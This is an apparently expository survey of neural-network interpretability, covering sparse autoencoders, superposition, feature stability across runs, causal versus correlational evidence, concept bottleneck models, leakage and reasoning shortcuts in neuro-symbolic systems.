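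The researchers then rotated this layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random combinations of them. The rotation loses no information, so reversing it before the next step would leave every picture's classification unchanged. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. If all directions were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same.

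Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a handful of top pictures resembled one another, and people can find a resemblance in many such groups. Bau and colleagues checked whether a region matched a concept on a fixed list, and they counted how many different concepts had a match. A random direction can pass the first test and fail the second if its top pictures look alike in some way that isn't on the list. The second test is better evidence about named concepts, but it misses units that detect something recognisable that nobody had labelled.

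Units probably stand out because a network applies its nonlinear step to each unit separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. This gives the units' axes a role in the calculation that other directions don't have. A language model applies no such step between its final representation and the scores for the next token, so the rotation theorems apply there.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports that for most of the concepts compared, single units were a better match than directions from a random rotation. But in AlexNet, principal components, which are directions chosen carefully rather than at random, were easier to interpret than units, so units aren't necessarily the best variables.

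Many units are also polysemantic. One unit in GoogLeNet, for instance, responds to both cats and cars. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discuss a recent argument by Nick Cammarata that such units often detect one coherent pattern, in this case a shape that cats and cars share. On this view, the unit seems to mix two things only because people have words for cats and cars but not for the shape. Zhang and colleagues infer that a unit is polysemantic only relative to a chosen list of concepts.

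### Three features in two units

The more common explanation of polysemantic units is superposition. Suppose a layer has only two units, but the network must represent three features of a text: whether it mentions snow, whether it mentions a court case and whether it is in French. The network can give the features directions in the plane that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for snow, (−0.5, 0.87) for court cases and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. It stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the products.

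| Features present | Activations of the two units | Reading for snow | Reading for court cases | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow and court cases | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only snow is present, the other two readings are negative, and the network can recover the right answer by replacing negative readings with zero. When two features are present, it still identifies both, but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. It also needs the nonlinear step of replacing negative readings with zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that in a purely linear network, overlapping directions would interfere with one another and hurt performance.

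Neither unit stands for just one of the three features. The first unit's activation rises for snow and falls for court cases and French, while the second's rises for court cases and falls for French. Someone studying the units one at a time would find them confusing, although the three directions have simple meanings.

In general, superposition means that a layer's activations x are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

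x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where m is larger than the number of units and most of the weights a are zero for any one input. The researcher sees only x and has to work out both the directions and the weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this problem. It calculates a list of feature strengths z from the activations, then uses z to rebuild them:

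z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of columns is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

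Nothing in this loss refers to human concepts. The method assumes that the features a network uses are sparse, and researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because activations alone don't determine a unique set of hidden variables.

The penalty can also favour the wrong features. When snow and court cases are both present in the invented example, two features of strength 1 rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "snow and court cases", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), also rebuilds them exactly, with a penalty of only λ. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary can therefore lower the penalty by learning the combined feature.

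A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually collect passages that activate a feature and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description. In a test called detection, a language model is given the description and new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those words activate the feature.

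### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder directly if they know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

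When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong features. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

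The test was demanding because it had 32 features for every dimension. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports an easier test, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, in which a standard sparse autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly when the penalty was well chosen. Nobody knows how many features a real language model stores, or whether it stores them in this form, so it is unclear which test is more realistic.

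### Retraining with another random seed

With a real network, researchers can at least check whether they get the same features twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights.

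The features of a sparse autoencoder have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders with an algorithm that maximizes the pairs' overall similarity. They did this twice, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two runs shared 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

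Two features with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so features that count as shared are similar but may still differ in meaning. In the school example, the loadings for verbal skill and general ability have a cosine of 0.87 and would count as a match. The threshold is stricter than this example suggests, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero.

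Some of the features that failed to reappear were meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on the detection test. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. An analyst who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have found the first feature or had any sign that it was missing.

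Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and autoencoders that use the penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used the penalty and smaller dictionaries, and reported that more than 90% of features were shared.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few features were near this average. Most appeared in almost every autoencoder, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

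Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the rebuilt activations and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Stable features were also closer to ordinary concepts. Their descriptions often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad topics, and 11% contained the word "substring", compared with 39% for unstable features.

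Individual unstable features rarely reappear from one run to the next, but as a group they occupy roughly the same part of the space each time. In the school tests, for example, verbal and numerical skill span the same plane as general ability and the leaning towards numbers, so two analysts could agree on the plane but disagree about both variables in it. Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features arise this way, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data.

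These results weaken the case against sparse autoencoders but don't eliminate it. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs is not an accident of the starting weights. But an analyst with a single run can't tell which features are stable, even if the autoencoder performs well overall. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features will reappear.

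### Changing the size of the dictionary

The analyst also has to choose how many features to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice matters by comparing eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They called a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be split into simpler ones).

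Their first method inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder rebuilt the activations better, the feature had added something new, and if it did worse, the feature duplicated information already there. The dictionary of 768 features was incomplete, because 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in it.

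They then tested whether the 49,152 features in a large dictionary could be broken down further, by training a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the features' directions from a list of only 2,304 items. This autoencoder used about four items for each feature and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into items for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby included an item for Ireland and one for words starting with R.

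The researchers tested whether these breakdowns made sense by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. A small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a feature for "blue square", because the penalty encourages such combinations.

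This is strong evidence against a single correct list of features, at least for this method and the two language models studied. It is weaker evidence that features fail to match human concepts, because people also have concepts at several levels of detail. "Einstein" is still a concept even though one can explain it with "scientist" and "German". In practice, a large dictionary may lack the general concept a researcher is looking for, because the concept is split among many specific features.

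A feature may seem to mean "starts with L" but not activate on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" activates instead. In a dictionary of about 4,000 features, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for words starting with S missed 682 of the test words it should have covered. On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" carried the information about the first letter instead. Someone who read only the examples that activated the S feature most strongly would not have found these misses.

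### Features found in random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether good descriptions of features show that a network has learned anything. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about language. For each layer they studied, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test.

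The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores fell to about chance, which shows that the test can detect some kinds of nonsense.

The features of the random networks were simple, and many responded to a single word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "small". Even a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, and a sparse autoencoder can find that pattern. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. One in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to phrases about economic development. Some of these broader features had accurate descriptions, which was rare in the random networks.

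The description of the "papers" feature is correct, and people know what the word means. But the feature reflects the text that the researchers put in, not training. A match between a feature and a human concept therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has learned or uses the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a complementary control on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They kept the trained language models but made part of the sparse autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well single features tracked known concepts such as sentiment, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

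The features in this version weren't entirely random, because they could change somewhat during training and the rest of the autoencoder could learn freely. The result shows that the usual scores can't distinguish a dictionary that contains the network's own features from one that contains only a workable set near its starting point, though it doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless.

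### From a description back to a feature

A good description should also make it possible to find what it describes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. They used about 169,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary, placing each one after a few examples of words and their first letters.

Their main test used descriptions of the overlap between two features. The researchers chose 120 pairs of features that were active on the same tokens at least five times as often as expected by chance. From 30 tokens that activated both features and 30 that did not, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule of at most 20 words for each pair. For 37 of the pairs, the rule worked well on new tokens. For each of these rules, the researchers then took all the tokens that satisfied it and looked for the most specific feature active on at least 70% of them.

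For 24 of the 37 pairs, the search ended at a third feature, which was active on far more tokens. A language model compared the meanings in 23 of these cases and judged them unrelated in 12. For example, one overlap was described as being about farming, but the search led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

Part of this failure comes from the search. The overlap typically contained only about a third of the tokens that satisfied its own description, so a feature had to be broad to cover 70% of them. In a related test, the researchers described features for the letters of the alphabet. The same search found the right feature from its description in 26% of cases, while searching for the feature with the best overall match found it in 66%.

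The letter features also show how a feature can come close to a human concept without matching it. For each letter and each autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues found the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. In only 5% of cases, at least 70% of the tokens that activated the feature started with the letter. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The letter features seemed to mean something like "this letter is near the start", but none of the simple rules the researchers tried fitted them well.

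The usual way of scoring descriptions can hide such a mismatch. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one rule for the B feature scored 0.93 on a test sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens of each type, so it had far fewer tokens that the rule should exclude than the vocabulary does. A description that is too broad scores well on such a sample even though it works badly in real use.

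Some overlaps between features had clear meanings that neither feature showed alone. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs of sorting and arranging, and both were active on verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete. Programmers would recognise this group as editing commands, but an investigator who described features one at a time would miss it.

### Correlation, intervention and counterfactuals

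All these descriptions concern what activates a feature, not what the feature does. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a ladder that Pearl developed for causal reasoning. Their example is refusal, in which a language model declines to answer a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses refusal.

| Evidence | Question about refusal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
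|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do the activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer represents refusal or produces it |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
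| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

An invented case shows why the first row is weak. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test set mentions a weapon and no harmless prompt does. A direction that tracks weapons will predict refusal perfectly. But if the model's refusals don't depend on that direction, removing it won't affect them. Researchers who call it "the refusal feature" would be making the mistake McDermott described of naming something after what they hoped it would be.

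Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions on the lowest rung. Training a sparse autoencoder shows that one sparse set of directions can rebuild the activations, though other sets might too. A description that passes the usual tests predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature causes. They argue that researchers often report such evidence in causal language.

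Their view that counterfactual claims are mostly unverifiable needs some qualification for neural networks. An engineer can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything else held fixed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a different treatment at the same moment. The engineer can observe the effect of that change on that prompt, but not whether the change altered only the intended concept. If a direction mixes refusal with politeness, adding it to the activations may produce a refusal for the wrong reason.

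### Features that change what a network does

Interventions have produced some of the best evidence that networks contain usable variables. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and others in which adding a direction to a language model's activations made the model refuse. The removal experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues show that stable features carry information the model needs to predict text. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports experiments that manipulated single units in image networks. In a network that generates pictures, these experiments revealed rules about which objects belong together in a scene.

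Success in such an experiment is evidence that a direction affects behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the direction is one of the network's own variables. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders supported precise edits to a language model. Partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Many different sets of directions may be good enough for steering a model, just as many pairs of axes can describe movement across a plane.

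Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a classifier read a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations in the direction the classifier used didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. The model may not have used the concept in the form the classifier detected.

There is also good evidence that some networks acquire concepts people already have. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats the general question as open but quotes a 2021 study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without being given human chess concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for a broad range of these concepts in its network and reported when in training, and in which layers, they appeared. The evidence is correlational, so it shows that the network contained this information but not how AlphaZero used it.

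Zhang and colleagues found a close match for an ordinary category in DINOv3, an image network. They trained sparse autoencoders on its representations of photographs in ten classes, including tench, a kind of fish. A single feature picked out the tench pictures with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When they trained the autoencoder without any tench pictures, no single feature did as well, but the best combination of features still scored 0.80. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a network even if no single autoencoder feature corresponds to it.

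People can sometimes learn a network's concepts as well. According to Joshi and colleagues, Lisa Schut and others improved the play of chess grandmasters in a 2023 study by teaching them concepts taken from a network. This suggests that people might be able to learn variables that have no name, although grandmasters are unusually well prepared to learn new ideas about chess.

### Whether different networks learn the same features

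Retraining a sparse autoencoder leaves the underlying network unchanged. If separately trained networks also learned the same variables, this would suggest that the variables come from the world rather than from chance in one training run. People learn from the same world, so they might share those variables too. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which this must happen.

Gerasimov and colleagues cite recent work that identified corresponding sparse autoencoder features in language models with different architectures. But finding some matches doesn't show what share of the features have a counterpart in another model.

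Another method is to insert layers from one network into another. If the combined network performs almost as well as the originals, the two represent the inputs in similar ways. Leask and colleagues, who adapted the method for their dictionaries, note that joining two networks usually requires a transformation between them. A good result therefore shows that the networks hold similar information, but their individual units or features may still differ. The theorems about language models likewise guarantee agreement only up to a linear transformation, and only when two models make identical predictions. Trained networks never make identical predictions, and in experiments their representations agreed only partly.

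Different networks can also become sensitive to some of the same patterns, even ones that people do not perceive. Szegedy and colleagues caused a network to misclassify pictures of digits by making changes too small for people to notice easily. Changes designed for one small network also caused a second network of a different size to misclassify 20% of the pictures. Random noise that altered the pixels more caused no errors in the second network.

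## Networks trained to contain named concepts

Designers can choose human concepts in advance and train one node of a network to signal each of them. Early systems of this kind fell out of favour because ordinary neural networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea and showed that the gap in accuracy could be small.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, and estimates a list of concepts, such as how large the bone spurs are. The second, f, predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from these estimates. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the nodes named after these concepts.

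Training requires examples for which people have recorded both the concepts c and the answer y. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce the loss

L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, the second penalizes wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. In sequential training, developers train g first and then train f on g's estimates. In independent training, they train f on the recorded concepts, so f doesn't receive g's estimates until the model is in use.

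Koh and colleagues tested all of these on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, and on telling apart 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray error (on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

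Using the concepts did not make predictions less accurate on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The design is attractive mainly because a person can correct the model while it is running. If the model labels a flaw in the X-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist can set the bone spur node to zero, and f will produce a new grade.

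Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the values radiologists recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, but a large improvement required several of them. The bird results are optimistic, because the simulation assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

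Independent training gave the best results once every concept had been corrected, because the output part, f, had learned from recorded concept values. One joint model, trained with a very small λ, became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts, because its output part depended on something in the nodes other than the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

A concept node usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so it can carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the bone-spur node outputs 0.95 when there is a spur and the joint is narrow, and 0.85 when there is a spur and the joint is wide. Both numbers mean "spur present", so the node passes any test of its accuracy, but f can use the difference between them to work out the width of the joint.

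Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training models to grade knee X-rays with only one concept each. If a node carried only its concept, the model could do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. Those predictors had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A node named after one symptom evidently carried most of the information the model needed to grade the knee.

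Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph affected each node. The node for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour did not pick out the leg. They cautioned that such maps may be unreliable for these models. The training labels may also explain the results, because every bird of a species had the same recorded attributes. A network that recognised the species by its head could therefore predict the right wing pattern without using the wing.

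Training g separately is not a sufficient remedy, even though g then has no reason to learn anything about the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained two nodes to signal "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits, but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network that received only the two nodes' outputs still judged odd or even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

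This happens because the node's output depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does. These small differences in output preserve much information about the digit's shape. Nodes trained on meaningless, randomly chosen distinctions leaked information in the same way.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had nodes for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third, so someone who knew only the true values of the first two could be right at most 75% of the time. Yet the jointly trained model ranked the "yes" cases above the "no" cases almost perfectly. Adding a spare node for the missing condition did not solve the problem, because the node didn't reliably learn that condition and sometimes encoded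 information about the other two.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

Accuracy tests miss leakage, so researchers have developed measures that compare learned nodes with true concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a node called "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify people as male. The paper measures how much better the learned nodes predict the answer than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed a measure based on information theory, but they tested it mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

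A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a readable model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two published measures to four designs, with one training run each. On the measure of extra information about the answer in the concept nodes, the original design scored 0.05, two later variants scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and a fourth design, ECBM, scored almost zero. ECBM scored so low only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

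The most direct remedy is to round each node to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists this alongside separate training. Rounding removes the information in the decimals, but a large set of yes-or-no nodes can still carry unintended information in its combinations, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with random concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the usual training only requires the concept to be predictable from the node. Its remedy also requires the node to be predictable from the concept. The bone-spur node in the invented example would fail this requirement, because knowing that there is a spur doesn't determine whether the node is at 0.95 or 0.85.

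Removing leakage can reduce accuracy if the concepts leave out something the task needs. A designer can add a side channel that carries the missing information straight from the input to the answer, but then correcting a concept may not fully correct its effect on the answer, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept. Mahinpei and colleagues suggested using leakage to check the list of concepts. If the model does much better with decimal concept values than with rounded ones, the list probably needs revising, and an expert can help find what is missing.

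### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Labelling every concept in every example takes a lot of work, so some designers supply a rule that connects the concepts to the answer and train the network only on the answers. These systems are called neuro-symbolic because a neural network estimates the concepts and a symbolic rule computes the answer from them. The concepts are hidden variables, and the rule is supposed to give them their meaning.

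*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses how networks trained to contain named concepts can learn the wrong ones. In a reasoning shortcut, a network assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs but still follows the rule and gets every training answer right. The simplest case uses pictures of two binary digits and the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the correct XOR, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

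| Digits in the pictures | Correct answer | Digits as the network reads them | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that misreads every digit can still get every answer right, and further training on answers then can't correct it. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports training a digit-reading network 20 times. The network learned to give the right answers in every run, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits.

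*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a symbol together with the set of things it applies to. Replacing "red" with the Latin "rubrum" is harmless, because both words apply to the same objects, but replacing it with "unum" (one) is not. In the swapped network, the node called "1" applies to pictures of 0, so its name is wrong by this definition, which is a more serious fault than being arbitrary.

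Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the readings that fit the answers. If g is the true list of digits, α(g) is the network's reading of it and β is the rule, the formula counts every α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

A network that reads each picture separately, and always in the same way, can read the digits correctly, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two fail on the pair 0, 1, which leaves one correct reading and one shortcut. If a network reads both pictures together, each of the four pairs has two readings that give the right answer. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities, 15 of which misread at least one pair.

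The design of the network can remove some shortcuts. In an experiment with the XOR of three digits, all the systems that Marconato and colleagues tested learned shortcuts when they could read the digits together, and none did when they had to read them separately. This result depends on the number of digits. If a network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it gets the wrong answer for three digits but still gets the right answer for two or four. With four digits, the models in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) read only 50% of the digits correctly.

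### Supervision that removes the ambiguity

For a network that processes each picture separately, direct labels for just one of the two digits are enough. If the network learns that pictures of 0 are 0, it can't swap the digits, and calling everything 0 would give wrong answers. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled picture of each digit for this purpose. This works only if the network also recognises other pictures of the digit as similar to the labelled one.

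A second task can also rule out the swapped reading. If the network must give the sum of the two digits as well as their XOR, that reading gives a wrong answer, because it turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a small set of digit pairs, using three neuro-symbolic systems. The systems scored about 0 out of 100 at reading the digits when trained only on sums, between 38 and 78 when trained only on products, and at least 98 when trained on both.

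A few labels aren't always enough. In another test, the training sums combined even digits with even ones and odd digits with odd ones, so a system could misread the digits in many ways and still get the sums right. Adding some digit labels raised the reading score to only 22 in one system and left it near 0 in the other two. Two of the systems reached 88 and 99 when the researchers also rewarded them for using all the digits about equally often.

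Shortcuts also arise in more practical tasks. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that signals "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian will always stop correctly. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71 out of 100 for its actions and 39 for its concepts. Training on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 61 but reduced the action score to 68.

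Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that people are likely to overlook such faults, because in ordinary logic programming the programmer decides what each symbol means. When a neural network supplies the values, the name `pedestrian` only expresses what the designer hopes the symbol means until somebody checks it. Designers can check some rules in advance. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as when red lights and pedestrians play interchangeable roles, and provides an algorithm that tests whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading.

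If nobody can remove the ambiguity, the system should at least express it. Given two different digits, it should assign a probability of one half to each of the readings 0, 1 and 1, 0. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that most current systems can't do this, because they treat the two digits as independent. If an independent model gives each digit an equal chance of being 0 or 1, it must give all four readings a probability of one quarter, including 0, 0 and 1, 1, which have the wrong XOR. A network that assigned probabilities to whole pairs learned both the right answers and the right uncertainty.

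Hidden nodes need no labels if a network builds them only from inputs that people already understand. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose nodes combine named inputs with AND, OR and NOT. The network recovered the exact rules for winning tic-tac-toe from finished games labelled by whether X had won. A person can read such a node's meaning from its definition, but only if the inputs are themselves meaningful, like "X in the centre square". A single pixel of a photograph has no comparable meaning.

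### Concepts that conflict with one another

Even accurate, well-separated concepts may be the wrong set for a task. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study cases where a missing concept makes the supplied ones appear to contradict each other. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

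Their test compares the supplied concepts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations without labels. It measures whether each pair of directions pushes the task's answer the same way (a positive similarity) or opposite ways (a negative one). Two supplied concepts r and l are frustrated by a feature j if

sign(similarity of r and l) ≠ sign(similarity of r and j × similarity of l and j)

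In the example, the distances to the two poles oppose each other, so their similarity is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so its similarity to each is negative and the product of those two similarities is positive. This product and the similarity between the distances have different signs, which suggests that the two supplied concepts leave something out.

Parisini and colleagues simulated 50 flat worlds and 50 round ones. The frustration score was significantly higher in the round worlds, but only when they weighted directions by their effect on the answer. Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two kinds of world. They also report finding frustration in real language and vision tasks. In their results, adding the missing concept changed how the model arranged the other concepts and brought those concepts closer to the unsupervised features.

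In those tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they had left out. If the missing concept were unknown, the test would yield only an unnamed direction, and someone would still have to work out what it represents. The direction also comes from a sparse autoencoder, which can produce different features when retrained. Still, the test gives an investigator a specific direction to examine, much as an unexplained dependence between weather reports and an orchard led Henrion's plant pathologist to add a missing node.

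### Language models with concept layers

Labelling concepts by hand becomes impractical for a model that has to deal with every subject people write about, so developers have automated the work. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method for images in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each picture fits each concept. The scores then serve as training targets. Because each node's link to its concept's name depends on these scores, the node also learns CLIP's mistakes.

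The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They first had another language model write short tags for 44 million passages, then grouped about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from "sports" to narrow technical topics and tones of voice. They then trained an annotator to recognise these concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text.

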